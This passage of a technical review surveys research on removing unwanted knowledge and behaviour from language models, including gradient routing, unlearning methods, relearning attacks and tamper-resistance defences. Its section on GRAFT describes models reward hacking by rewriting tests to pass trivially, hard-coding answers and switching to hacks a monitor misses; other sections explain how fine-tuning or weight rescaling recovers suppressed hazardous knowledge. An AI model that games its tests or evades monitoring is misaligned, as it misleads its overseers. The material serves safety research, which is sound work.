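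The earlier version masked the gradients of activations instead of weights. This changed the gradients that reached earlier layers, and it still let forget data update the output matrix $W_2$. The gradient of $W_2$ is the product of the hidden units' outputs and the error signal at the layer's output, so blocking the signal that travels back through the hidden units doesn't affect it. In a comparison on Wikipedia text, a model trained on filtered data took about 20% of its run to reach the losses that the earlier version had at the end of training.

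Deletion sets both the incoming and outgoing weights of each designated unit to zero, so the unit should receive no gradient afterwards, for the reason given in the last section. If training resumes with a fresh optimizer, any relearning therefore has to happen in the other weights.

### Removing Spanish and removing biology

To control the labelling errors exactly, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. In each block, they designated one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 hidden units for later deletion. They put all labelled Spanish in the forget group and a quarter of the English in the retain group, and left the rest of the English unlabelled. They then moved varying amounts of Spanish into the unlabelled group to imitate a classifier that misses some of it.

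When 1% of the Spanish text was unlabelled, SGTM removed nearly as much of the model's knowledge of Spanish as perfect filtering did, and more than a filter that missed the same 1%. The SGTM model was slightly worse at English, performing about as well as the model trained with the imperfect filter did after 80% of its training.

The researchers also measured *leakage*, which is the amount of Spanish an ordinary model would have to train on to match the routed model's Spanish loss after deletion, divided by the amount of unlabelled Spanish. In one run, the routed model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, but its loss after deletion matched that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of about 0.7%. Filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition, because a filtered model trains normally on whatever the filter misses. At 64 million parameters, leakage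 stayed between 0.5% and 2% until more than 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. Leakage was higher in smaller models, the smallest of which had 8 million parameters.

Next, the researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and removed biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. They labeled articles with Wikipedia's topic classifier, so some biology was bound to remain in articles filed under other subjects. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which dropped only biology articles, and a strict one, which also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science. The table shows the *compute penalty*, the share of training compute that an ordinary model could do without and still match each model's loss. A negative value means the ordinary model would need more compute.

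| Test text | SGTM | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry and earth science | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| General subjects | 5–6% | −10% | −15% |

SGTM removed the most knowledge of biology and kept more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did. On general subjects, it did as well as an ordinary model trained with 5% or 6% less compute (Shilov and colleagues give both figures). The filtered models did better than an ordinary model on general subjects because they used the compute saved on biology to train on other articles.

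### How quickly the deleted biology returned

To see whether the knowledge of biology had been removed or only hidden, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of each model on an equal mixture of biology and other text. They counted the steps until its loss on biology text fell to the ordinary model's. For comparison, they also tested the ordinary model after applying RMU, an unlearning method that corrupts a trained model's activations on unwanted text.

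| Model | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

The biology came back in every model, including the filtered ones, which are close to the never-trained references from the first section. The routed model needed 92 million tokens, as much text as the strictly filtered model and about seven times as much as the RMU model. That is about two-thirds of all the biology in the training set, which looks much more like learning the subject again than uncovering hidden knowledge. Deletion can remove knowledge about as thoroughly as leaving the labelled articles out of training, but later training can still teach the model that material.

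SGTM might have relearned slowly because it was a slightly worse model overall. To check this, Shilov and colleagues stopped the filtered runs early, when their loss on general subjects matched SGTM's. SGTM then took about as long to recover as the weakly filtered model and had a higher biology loss than the strictly filtered one for roughly the first 100 steps. Its biology loss fell faster at first than the weakly filtered model's, and then the two curves met. They conclude that the deletion had removed some of the biology knowledge only superficially.

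A more serious limitation is that the routed model hadn't learned much biology even before the deletion, when its compute penalty on the subject was already 85%. The relearning test therefore compares RMU, applied to a model that knew biology well, with a deletion from a model that barely knew it. A looser version designated more units and let biology data update the embeddings and the output matrices. It learned far more biology and still lost most of it, with a penalty of 30% before the deletion and 88% after, but the relearning figures come from the stricter version.

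Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, address part of this problem with a separate removable module for each subject. Their score for a model is the share of an ordinary model's training that gives the same loss, so 1 means no loss of ability. In a 26-million-parameter model trained on stories, the modules kept a score of 0.95 on their own topics while they were switched on. The researchers then removed modules and fine-tuned briefly on the missing topics:

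| Method | Score on removed topics | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Routed modules | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt, an unlearning method | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The scores on removed topics start high because one children's story teaches a model a lot about others. The routed and filtered models gained the same amount from fine-tuning, while the model treated with MaxEnt recovered almost completely. Routing's results also stayed close to filtering's in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters trained on subjects such as virology and cybersecurity. Larger models resisted fine-tuning better, but the attack always used about half a million tokens per subject, which is a smaller fraction of a larger model's training data.

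Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, divided the data much more finely. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. Some neurons in each layer were active for every article, and each article also activated its own fixed set of 100 from a pool of 8,000 "sink" neurons. Switching off an article's sinks removed most facts found only in that article but left facts that also appeared in other articles. In a separate test on the Harry Potter books, removal by this method withstood a relearning attack that undid ordinary gradient-based unlearning in fewer than ten steps.

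All these attacks train directly on the missing material. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) tested later training on other data. They used gradient masks to write personal details of invented people into known weights of models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and then applied several unlearning methods. One method was given the locations of the details to forget and changed only those weights. They then fine-tuned each model to answer questions about other invented people and prompted it 200 times for the forgotten details. The method that was given the locations leaked the fewest email addresses, but still leaked some. For phone and licence numbers, it did no better than the best method without them. Because it adjusted the chosen weights instead of deleting them, the result is stronger evidence for accurate targeting than for deletion.

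### Routing reward hacking into a removable adapter

In reinforcement learning, the unwanted behaviour appears during training instead of coming from a fixed set of documents. One such behaviour is *reward hacking*, which means earning reward in a way the developers didn't intend, such as rewriting a test so that it always passes. A monitor can flag some of these hacks, but if developers penalise what it flags, the model may switch to hacks that the monitor misses.

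Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, use the monitor only to decide which weights to update. Their method, GRAFT, works as follows:

1. Freeze the original model and add two small sets of neurons to every feedforward layer, a *retain adapter* and a *forget adapter*.
2. Let the model attempt tasks with both adapters switched on, and reward it without regard to the monitor.
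3. Update both adapters on attempts that the monitor doesn't flag. On flagged attempts, update only the forget adapter, with twice the usual gradient.
4. Alongside this, train the retain adapter by itself on *anchor* tasks, usually ones where hacking is impossible.
5. Delete the forget adapter at the end.

The learning algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the average reward for the same problem. GRAFT leaves flagged attempts out of that average because hacks tend to earn high rewards, which would raise it and make honest attempts look worse than they are.

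The doubling in step 3 keeps the total pressure to learn a flagged behaviour the same as without routing. Otherwise the monitor would in effect weaken the reward for the hacks it detects, and the model could again learn to prefer the hacks it misses. Standard Adam would cancel this adjustment. Suppose the monitor flags half the attempts in every batch, all attempts have the same gradient $g$ for a given weight, and there are no anchor tasks. The average gradient is then $\tfrac12 g$ for the retain adapter and $\tfrac12 g + 2\cdot\tfrac12 g = \tfrac32 g$ for the forget adapter. Adam divides each by its own typical size, so both adapters take a step of about one learning rate, $\eta$, and the threefold difference disappears. Flagged attempts still add nothing to the retain adapter's gradient, but Adam scales up the gradient from the unflagged ones.

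Ward and colleagues therefore compute the second moment from the gradient that the adapter would have received without routing:

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g_{\text{routed}}, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g_{\text{unrouted}}^2.$$

In the example, the unrouted gradient is $g$ for both adapters, so the steps become $0.5\eta$ and $1.5\eta$. They add up to $2\eta$, the same as without routing.

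In the main experiment, researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles that required both a solution and a test to check it. The monitor could detect tests rewritten to pass trivially but no other hacks. When flagged attempts were penalized, the model stopped using trivial tests and instead removed a rule from the test in about 26% of attempts, which the monitor could not detect. With GRAFT, the model learned to write trivial tests, and deleting the forget adapter removed that behavior. The researchers also tested the trained model on two other sets of coding problems.

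| Problems | Hack rate of the starting model | With both adapters | After deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic puzzles used in training | 4.7% | Up to 38% (trivial tests only) | 1.6% |
| HumanEval | 1.4% | 8.7% | 1.2% |
| LeetCode | 11.5% | 39.6% | 9.9% |

After the deletion, the model solved roughly 16 percentage points more puzzles than the starting model did, so it had kept much of the useful training. On the LeetCode problems, most of the hacks hard-coded the expected answers, which was impossible in the arithmetic puzzles, so the forget adapter had apparently learned a more general tendency to hack. Without routing, deleting the same adapter left a hack rate of about 22% on the puzzles, so deleting an arbitrary half of the new weights isn't enough.

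The researchers also fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on recorded coding sessions. Half of the sessions contained hacks, but only a fifth of the hacks were labeled. After the deletion, the model hacked in none of 99 new tasks, even with a prompt that told it to look for shortcuts. With the same prompt, the model before fine-tuning and a model trained on perfectly filtered data each hacked in about 30% of tasks, and the model with unrouted adapters hacked in about 80%. Without the prompt, most methods had hack rates below about 5%, too low to distinguish them with one training run each.

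GRAFT failed in several ways in smaller experiments with a 135-million-parameter model:

- In a sorting task that also rewarded copying the list unsorted, the model came to copy every time. It then never produced a sorted list, so there was no good behaviour to reward. A penalty did slightly better.
- In an addition task that also rewarded filler words, GRAFT worked when the monitor could see one group of words. When the researchers swapped the visible and invisible groups, the final model hacked about 60% of the time.
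- Without anchor training, performance on the intended task fell almost to zero in two of the six environments, although the 8-billion-parameter model did about as well without it.

Ward and colleagues did not test further training after the deletion, so it is unknown whether hacking would become more common again. It probably would if ordinary reinforcement learning resumed on the same puzzles. The starting model hacked in only 4.7% of attempts, and ordinary training raised this to more than half. After GRAFT the rate is 1.6%, so some hacks would still occur and be rewarded, and the forget adapter would no longer be there to absorb the updates.

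### Whether the designated weights absorb unlabelled examples

Absorption matters because no classifier will find every unwanted example. A small calculation shows how it could work, and why it depends on the network's structure. Suppose the designated weights contribute $f$ to an output, the other weights contribute $r$, and training pushes $f + r$ towards 1. A share $p$ of the unwanted examples has labels and updates only $f$, while the rest update both. If $f$ and $r$ are single weights, then under plain gradient descent from zero $r$ grows $1-p$ times as fast as $f$, and ends at

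$$r = \frac{1-p}{2-p}.$$

When half the labels are missing, a third of the unwanted function ends up in weights that survive the deletion. If the labelled examples were filtered out instead, the network would keep the whole function, because it would eventually learn all of it from the unlabelled half.

Now suppose each contribution is the product of an incoming and an outgoing weight of equal size, as in a simple hidden unit. The gradient on each weight is then proportional to the other, so a contribution that is already larger also grows faster:

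$$\frac{r}{r_0} = \left(\frac{f}{f_0}\right)^{1-p}.$$

If both start at 0.01 and half the labels are missing, $r$ ends at about 0.095, less than a third of its value in the first case. Adam would probably weaken this head start, because it enlarges small gradients.

Ward and colleagues found that behaviour separated less cleanly in LoRA adapters, which add a low-rank change to an existing weight matrix. This fits the difference between the two cases. Two unrestricted changes to the same matrix receive identical gradients on every unrouted example, much like $f$ and $r$ in the first case. Adapters with their own hidden units don't have this problem.

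The leakage of 0.5% to 2% in the Spanish experiment is the best evidence that something like absorption happens. Shilov and colleagues also looked for the mechanism directly by comparing the size of the gradient with the size of the weights. When they fed the trained model Spanish and English without any masks, Spanish mainly updated the designated weights and English mainly updated the others. But the other weights received only slightly larger updates from English than from Spanish, which is hard to reconcile with such low leakage. The researchers suggest that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size. This model had also trained with perfect labels, so the measurement shows where gradients go after the designated weights have learned Spanish, but not how those weights come to learn it when labels are missing.

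Roland and colleagues report an equally large effect on behaviour but do not test its cause. In an 800-million-parameter model with half the labels missing, the score on removed subjects was 0.60 with routing and 0.85 with filtering. Even with full labels, half of the batches of specialised text updated the shared weights, yet removing a module worked about as well as filtering. Most of the learning probably took place in the modules rather than in the shared weights.

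The evidence is weaker in reinforcement learning. In exploratory experiments on small models, Ward and colleagues did not find the strong separation in gradient norms that Shilov and colleagues had reported. They point out that two other mechanisms could protect the retain adapter. The model may settle on a hack that the monitor detects and never try the others, as happened in the arithmetic puzzles. Or the forget adapter may already make an undetected hack likely, so that the hack produces only a small update anywhere. The first mechanism can't explain the fine-tuning result, because the recorded sessions were fixed in advance, but the second could.

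Designated weights can also absorb things developers want to keep. In *Memorization Sinks* (2025), an earlier paper by Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, gradient masks confined updates from repeated passages to one group of neurons and updates from all other text to another. The network performed worse than an ordinary one even before any deletion, and deleting the first group harmed its general performance more the longer it had trained. SGTM and GRAFT train part of the time without the designated weights, which is meant to keep the rest of the network from depending on them.

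Absorption also requires the designated weights to be active. Once they are deleted, any biology in the later training data will update the remaining weights, as it would in a filtered model. A developer could delay the deletion until after post-training, but Roland and colleagues say they don't know whether post-training would preserve or erode the separation.

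## Unlearned knowledge under later fine-tuning

Developers have to set up gradient routing before training starts. When they find hazardous or private knowledge in a finished model, they usually turn to *unlearning*, which trains the model further so that it loses the knowledge in the forget set but keeps its performance on the retain set. The developer, or anyone who has downloaded the weights, may then fine-tune the model further. Most unlearning methods that researchers have tested with further fine-tuning quickly lose their effect, sometimes even when the new data are unrelated to the forgotten subject.

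### How unlearning suppresses knowledge

The simplest method, gradient ascent, raises the loss on the forget set. That loss has no upper limit, so the updates don't shrink once the unwanted answers have stopped, and they go on to wreck the rest of the model. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, proposed a loss, known as NPO, whose updates fade. Let $r$ be the probability that the model now gives to a forget-set answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. NPO minimises

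$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+r^{\beta}\right)\right],$$

where $\beta$ is a positive setting. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent update for each example multiplied by

$$W = \frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}.$$

At the start $r = 1$ and $W = 1$, so both methods take the same first step. With $\beta = 1$, $W$ has dropped to about 0.02 by the time an answer is a hundred times less likely than it was. This drop prevents the collapse, but it also suggests how knowledge could remain. The loss depends only on how likely the forbidden text is, so a change that blocks an answer in the last few layers lowers the loss just as well as one that erases the fact. Once the answer is unlikely, further training does almost nothing to remove whatever remains of the fact.

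*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) works on activations instead of answers. It picks a layer and a random vector $u$, and trains the model so that its activations $h$ on forget text move towards $u$ while those on retain text stay near their original values $h_0$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\lVert h - c\,u\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\lVert h - h_0\rVert^2.$$

Here $c$ sets the size of the target and $\alpha$ sets the weight on retain text. On a question about viruses, the later layers now receive something close to noise, and the model does little better than guessing. But the weights that store the facts may be intact. The network must also still distinguish forget text from other text, or it would scramble both. If later training undoes the scrambling, all the knowledge it blocked returns at once. In the last section's Wikipedia experiment, a model treated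 with RMU regained its biology knowledge with about a seventh of the text that the routed model needed.

Linear probes can miss knowledge hidden in this way. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that probes on RMU models score poorly even though jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's restrictions) can still extract the knowledge. They therefore designed a test for knowledge in the weights that doesn't depend on activations or on finding the right prompt.

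### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger start from a definition. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, a model that had truly unlearned the date should have ended up with the same weights, apart from the randomness of training. Formally, if $Y$ is the answer to a question and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning, the mutual information $I(U(\theta);Y)$ should be zero. Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so they estimate it as follows:

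1. Collect facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and split them at random into two sets, T and V.
2. Make the model unlearn both sets.
3. Fine-tune it on T only.
4. Test it on V.

Nothing in T reveals the answers in V, so if fine-tuning on T raises accuracy on V, the answers must already have been in the weights. The unlearning suppressed both sets in the same way, and retraining on T undoes the suppression for V as well. To check that the facts were independent, Deeb and Roger ran the retraining step with invented birthdays that the model had never seen. Its accuracy on the held-out birthdays reached at most 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

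They then tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three sets of facts from pretraining: the years of historical events, questions from the general exam MMLU, and WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons and cyberattacks. There were 628 facts in T and 157 in V each time. The unlearning methods were RMU, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on retain data, and training on wrong answers. Results came as a *recovery rate*:

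$$\frac{\text{accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining on T}}{\text{accuracy on V of the original model after retraining on T}}.$$

The rate was above 88% for every method and every set of facts, among models that had lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on other material. Because the original model gets the same retraining, any gain from practising the question format should largely cancel out. Guessing alone earns 25%, so the rate is not the share of facts recovered. If the original model scored 80%, a model that had lost all the facts would still have a rate of about 31%. A rate of 88% would then mean a score of 70.4%, which is about 83% of the original model's accuracy above chance.

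Retraining still brought back most of the forgotten years even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on other material to 25%. Deeb and Roger also built a case where they could be sure the knowledge was still there. They taught a model invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn them by training only the second half. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%.

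A low score on V is weaker evidence than a high one. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, uncovering the facts in T might not uncover those in V. The test also needs facts that are independent of each other, so it can't be used for skills such as programming.

Deeb and Roger also tested unlearning on birthdays that the model had learned in ordinary fine-tuning. The recovery rate was still high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods, close to what guessing would give. They suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easier to reverse. They tried only one dataset of fine-tuned facts, but many unlearning studies use TOFU, the benchmark of 200 invented authors from the first section, which models also learn by fine-tuning. Results on TOFU may therefore make unlearning look more durable than it is for knowledge from pretraining.

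The split between T and V also addresses the first section's concern that a relearning test may teach the knowledge again. Feng, Xu and colleagues show in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some evaluations add substantial new information to the model. A different problem affects any multiple-choice score. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a LessWrong post, reports that only 40–47% of the recovered answers looked genuine when someone read the model's responses. The rest came with contradictory reasoning or degenerate text.

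### Recovery from harmless text

Someone who retrains on T is trying to undo the unlearning. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, also tested fine-tuning with no such purpose. Their own unlearning method, K-FADE, takes a few large steps of the form

$$\Delta\theta \propto (G+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla L_F,$$

where $L_F$ is a loss that rises as the forget-set text becomes less likely, $G$ measures how strongly each change of the weights would alter the model's output on retain text, and $\lambda$ keeps the inverse stable. The step is therefore longest in directions that retain text hardly depends on. On the biology part of WMDP, K-FADE reduced a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 64.3% to 30.1%. RMU and a third method, ELM, which steers the model towards fluent but uninformative answers, gave almost the same score.

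The researchers then fine-tuned each model for 200 steps on Wikipedia text, on harmless biology papers, or on a small part of the forget set. The models regained nearly all the biology knowledge they had lost. Wikipedia text alone restored the RMU and ELM models to their original scores. K-FADE's unlearning was the most resistant to Wikipedia text, but training on related documents reversed it.

At eight passages per step, the run covered 1,600 passages. So little general encyclopedia text is very unlikely to have taught the model specialist biology, so the knowledge was almost certainly still in the weights. This test is the closest one here to resumed pretraining, where the later text is broad and nobody is trying to undo anything. If a developer applied RMU or ELM partway through pretraining, the effect would probably disappear soon after training resumed.

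It isn't obvious why harmless text should have this effect. The results in *BLUR* pointed to a shared subject, while Yoon and colleagues argue that a shared sentence form matters more. They measure form by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one sentence into another:

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of edits}}{\text{length of the longer sentence}}.$$

In the first section's experiment with invented authors, questions about other authors' names had a similarity score of 0.45 with the forgotten questions, compared with 0.23 for other questions about the forgotten authors. Fine-tuning on the more similar set also restored more names after unlearning with NPO and SCRUB. It restored the names completely after SCRUB, even though SCRUB had suppressed them soonest. In the unlearned model, sentences with the same form as the forgotten ones produced similar activations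 and gradients, so a training step on either had nearly the same effect. In a separate test on Harry Potter, meaningless filler text restored about as much knowledge as passages about the books.

Sentence form probably can't explain all of the recovery. Wikipedia prose looks nothing like the multiple-choice questions on which McKinney and colleagues saw accuracy return, although it may resemble the documents they used for unlearning. Still, the explanation suggests paraphrasing the forget set into many different forms before unlearning. Yoon and colleagues report that this suppressed the recovery caused by training on harmless data, made forgetting faster and did less damage to other abilities. It takes little extra text for a list of questions about ten authors, but covering a subject that appears in many wordings across a pretraining set would be much harder.

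### Making recovery slower

Several defences try to make the forgotten knowledge slow to return, whether or not it has left the weights. *Sharpness-aware minimisation* (SAM) looks for weights at which the unlearning holds not only at the current point but also at every point nearby. With $L$ for the unlearning loss and $\rho$ for a small distance, it solves

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho} L(\theta+\epsilon).$$

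The model is then in a flat region, where a small change to the weights in any direction shouldn't bring the knowledge back. Each step needs two gradient calculations, one to find the worst nearby point and one to improve the loss there, so training takes about twice as much computation.

*Tampering attack resistance* (TAR) is a form of *meta-learning*, in which training simulates what will happen to the model later. It simulates an attack by fine-tuning a copy of the model on unwanted material, measures how much the copy has learned, and adjusts the original weights so that the next copy learns less. Simulating many attacks takes a lot of computation, and the protection may not extend to other kinds of attack. Deeb and Roger note that TAR's developers found it vulnerable to fine-tuning that trains only a small number of weights. According to McKinney and colleagues, defences built to withstand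 fine-tuning tend to change the model's behaviour on unrelated material.

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods by training unlearned versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to relearn the biology part of WMDP at five learning rates.

| Method | Accuracy before relearning | After 510 steps at the lowest learning rate | Steps to reach 60–65% at the four other rates |
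|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26% | 56% | 23–40 |
| NPO | 28% | 51% | 40–66 |
| NPO with SAM | 28% | 46% | 43–73 |
| TAR | 29% | 31% | 66–126 |

SAM delayed recovery of the unlearned knowledge by a few steps at most learning rates. TAR blocked nearly all recovery at the lowest learning rate, but at the others it lasted about 1.4 to 1.9 times as long as NPO before failing. Testing only at the lowest rate would have overstated TAR's resistance to fine-tuning.

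*Immunization* is meant to shape the loss so that gradient descent makes slow progress on unwanted data. Earlier versions raised the *condition number* $\kappa$, the ratio of the steepest curvature to the shallowest. A standard result for bowl-shaped losses gives a bound on the squared distance to the minimum that shrinks by a factor of $1-1/\kappa$ per step, so at $\kappa = 1{,}000$ the bound takes about 690 steps to halve. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* that this is only an upper bound on the distance, and actual training can be much faster. If the harmful loss has a steep slope at the released weights, it can fall quickly however large $\kappa$ is.

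Their method, BECON, therefore also creates a *plateau*, a region where the harmful loss hardly changes. A single step of length $\rho$ down the harmful loss $L_H$ reduces it by roughly $\rho\,\lVert\nabla L_H\rVert$. BECON calculates this reduction during safety training and penalises it, which shrinks the gradient. It also estimates the largest and smallest curvature from the gradients of small groups of harmful examples, then widens the gap between them. The method requires harmful training examples and several extra gradient calculations per step. Nguyen and colleagues report that immunized models resist relearning better after unlearning and remain largely trainable on harmless tasks. However, their theory assumes plain gradient descent, and a plateau that only scales gradients down should slow Adam less.

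Rosati and colleagues prove a more general limit on defences that work by slowing training. For example, a network that outputs $ab$ with loss $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$ has a steepest curvature of $a^2+b^2=2$ at $a=b=1$, and gradient descent is stable at step sizes up to 1. At $a=100$ and $b=0.01$ the output is the same, but the curvature is about 10,000, and any step size above 0.0002 makes training diverge. The second network is much harder to fine-tune, but someone who notices the imbalance can remove the difficulty by rescaling $a$ and $b$.

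Their own defence, SpecDef, does this to whole weight matrices. It multiplies the largest *singular values*, the factors by which a matrix stretches its inputs most, and inserts a second matrix that cancels the effect on the output. Treating ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter model takes under 15 seconds. But SpecDef also slows harmless fine-tuning, and an attacker who knows enough can restore fast training, although doing so increases the model's size linearly. The proof covers a broad class of methods that control the speed of training. SpecDef may still be useful against accidental loss of a safeguard, because someone fine-tuning for another purpose has less reason to look for the rescaling.

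Nguyen and colleagues see this limit as consistent with their view that curvature alone isn't enough. But a plateau also works by slowing the descent, so adding one may not avoid the problem. Rosati and colleagues conclude that lasting protection will need methods that do something other than control the speed of training.

### Choosing what to change

Perhaps unlearning fails because it changes the parts of the model that later training restores most easily. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, tested this idea on the *principal components* of a model's activations, which are perpendicular directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them. Unlearning by gradient ascent mostly changed the first few components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. Relearning reversed much less of the change along lower-ranked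 components.

A simplified model of training predicts this. After $T$ relearning steps, the share of the change that relearning has reversed along component $k$ is about

$$1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T},$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that component and $c$ is a constant. If relearning reverses half the change along a dominant component in 10 steps, it needs 1,000 steps to do the same along a component with a hundredth of the variance. The rule resembles the one for displacements in the bowl, with variance in place of curvature.

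*Minor component unlearning* (MCU) uses this pattern. It calculates the average activation and the leading components on the forget set, then removes them from the activations before computing the unlearning loss. Xiao and colleagues combined MCU with CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant components from the gradients. They applied the combination to RMU and to MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of feedforward layers on forget text to be perpendicular to the original ones. They then ran Deeb and Roger's test on the cybersecurity part of WMDP, where the original model scored 57.6%. It scored 65.1% on MMLU.

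| Method | After unlearning | After retraining on T | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% | 49.3% |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0% | 50.5% | 64.1% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7% | 43.3% | 64.7% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% | 60.4% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

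MCU did little by itself, and for MLP Breaking, most of the improvement came from CIR. But the full combination kept accuracy near chance after retraining and lowered the MMLU score by less than half a point, which is an unusually good result for knowledge from pretraining. The test used a fixed amount of retraining, however, and the formula implies that even minor components return eventually. Xiao and colleagues argue that they might not, because the relearning gradients along them average out across examples.

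Another proposal is to move the weights as far as possible from the original model. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) found that the distance between the original and unlearned weights helped to predict resistance to relearning in image classifiers. But in *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) show that weights can move far while the model keeps most of the knowledge. They added random noise to a 14-billion-parameter model, which moved its weights nearly as far as their unlearning method did. Its score on the cybersecurity questions fell only from 58.3% to 56.2%, so relearning had little to restore.

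They argue that whether an edit survives depends on which weights it changes. The gradient of a weight $W_{ij}$ contains the factor $x_j$, the activation of the input that the weight reads. If that input is inactive on the later data, the weight receives no gradient and an edit to it stays, much like the zeroed units in the section on resets. Their method, *forget-retain pruning* (FRP), ranks feedforward weights by how much more active their inputs are on forget text than on retain text, and by the weights' magnitude. It sets about 3% of them to zero. The protection should weaken once the later data include the forgotten material, because that material activates those inputs again.

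On the cybersecurity questions, FRP's unlearning survived fine-tuning on harmless data. Accuracy went from 42.9% after unlearning to 41.7% after fine-tuning, while an RMU model's accuracy rose from 47.9% to 55.2%. But FRP had removed less than half of the model's original above-chance accuracy, and it reduced the MMLU score from 78.8% to 66.8%.

Chen and colleagues also tried much longer relearning in a 1-billion-parameter model that had unlearned facts about 20 of TOFU's 200 authors. They fine-tuned it on those facts mixed with the retained ones. *Extraction strength* is the share of an answer that the model can complete when given the beginning, so 1 means it needs no help.

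| Passes through the data | Never trained on these authors | FRP | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.060 | 0.062 | 0.085 | 0.035 |
| 1 | 0.068 | 0.120 | 0.137 | 0.461 |
| 5 | 0.126 | 0.318 | 0.404 | 0.936 |
| 10 | 0.365 | 0.752 | 0.820 | 0.999 |

Models unlearned with each of the three methods eventually recovered most of the knowledge. Some of this was new learning, since the data contained the answers and the never-trained model improved too. After one pass, the gap between the never-trained model and the unlearned model was 0.39 for RMU, 0.07 for NPO and 0.05 for FRP, but by the tenth pass it had grown to 0.46 for NPO and 0.39 for FRP. Something that sped up relearning had evidently survived both NPO and FRP, and a short test would have missed most of its effect.

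Recovery was less predictable when the models were trained on the retained authors alone. One RMU model rose from 0.056 to 0.291 after a single pass, while a differently trained one barely changed. FRP rose from 0.062 to 0.100, but its general usefulness was again much lower, at 0.408 against 0.593 for the never-trained model. Lower usefulness doesn't explain all of FRP's advantage. When the researchers ran both methods at several strengths and compared versions of similar usefulness, the RMU versions regained 1.9 to 4.9 times as much as the FRP versions after one pass through the forgotten and retained facts together.

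### Distilling the model or filtering its data

If an unlearned model behaves correctly but still contains the knowledge, a developer can copy the behaviour into other weights. In *distillation*, one network (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee and colleagues (2025) began by showing why correct behaviour isn't enough. They trained a model that had the unwanted knowledge to imitate one that had never had it. Even after this idealised form of unlearning, a little fine-tuning brought the knowledge back, because it was still in the student's weights.

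A student that starts from random weights has no such machinery. It learns only from the teacher's outputs, so it doesn't acquire knowledge that those outputs never reveal. Training a new network takes a lot of compute, so Lee and colleagues also tried a version called UNDO that takes less. It starts the student from a copy of the unlearned model with its weights shrunk and mixed with random noise, much as in shrink-and-perturb. More noise destroys more of the hidden knowledge but also more of everything else, so the student needs more training to recover.

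On synthetic language and arithmetic tasks, UNDO's strongest setting resisted relearning as well as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. It used 60–80% of the compute of retraining and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. UNDO also made unlearning more robust on WMDP. Unlike the defences that slow training, distillation removes the knowledge from the final weights, so an attacker can't recover it by rescaling them. The protection depends on the initial unlearning step, because a teacher whose outputs still contain the knowledge will pass it on.

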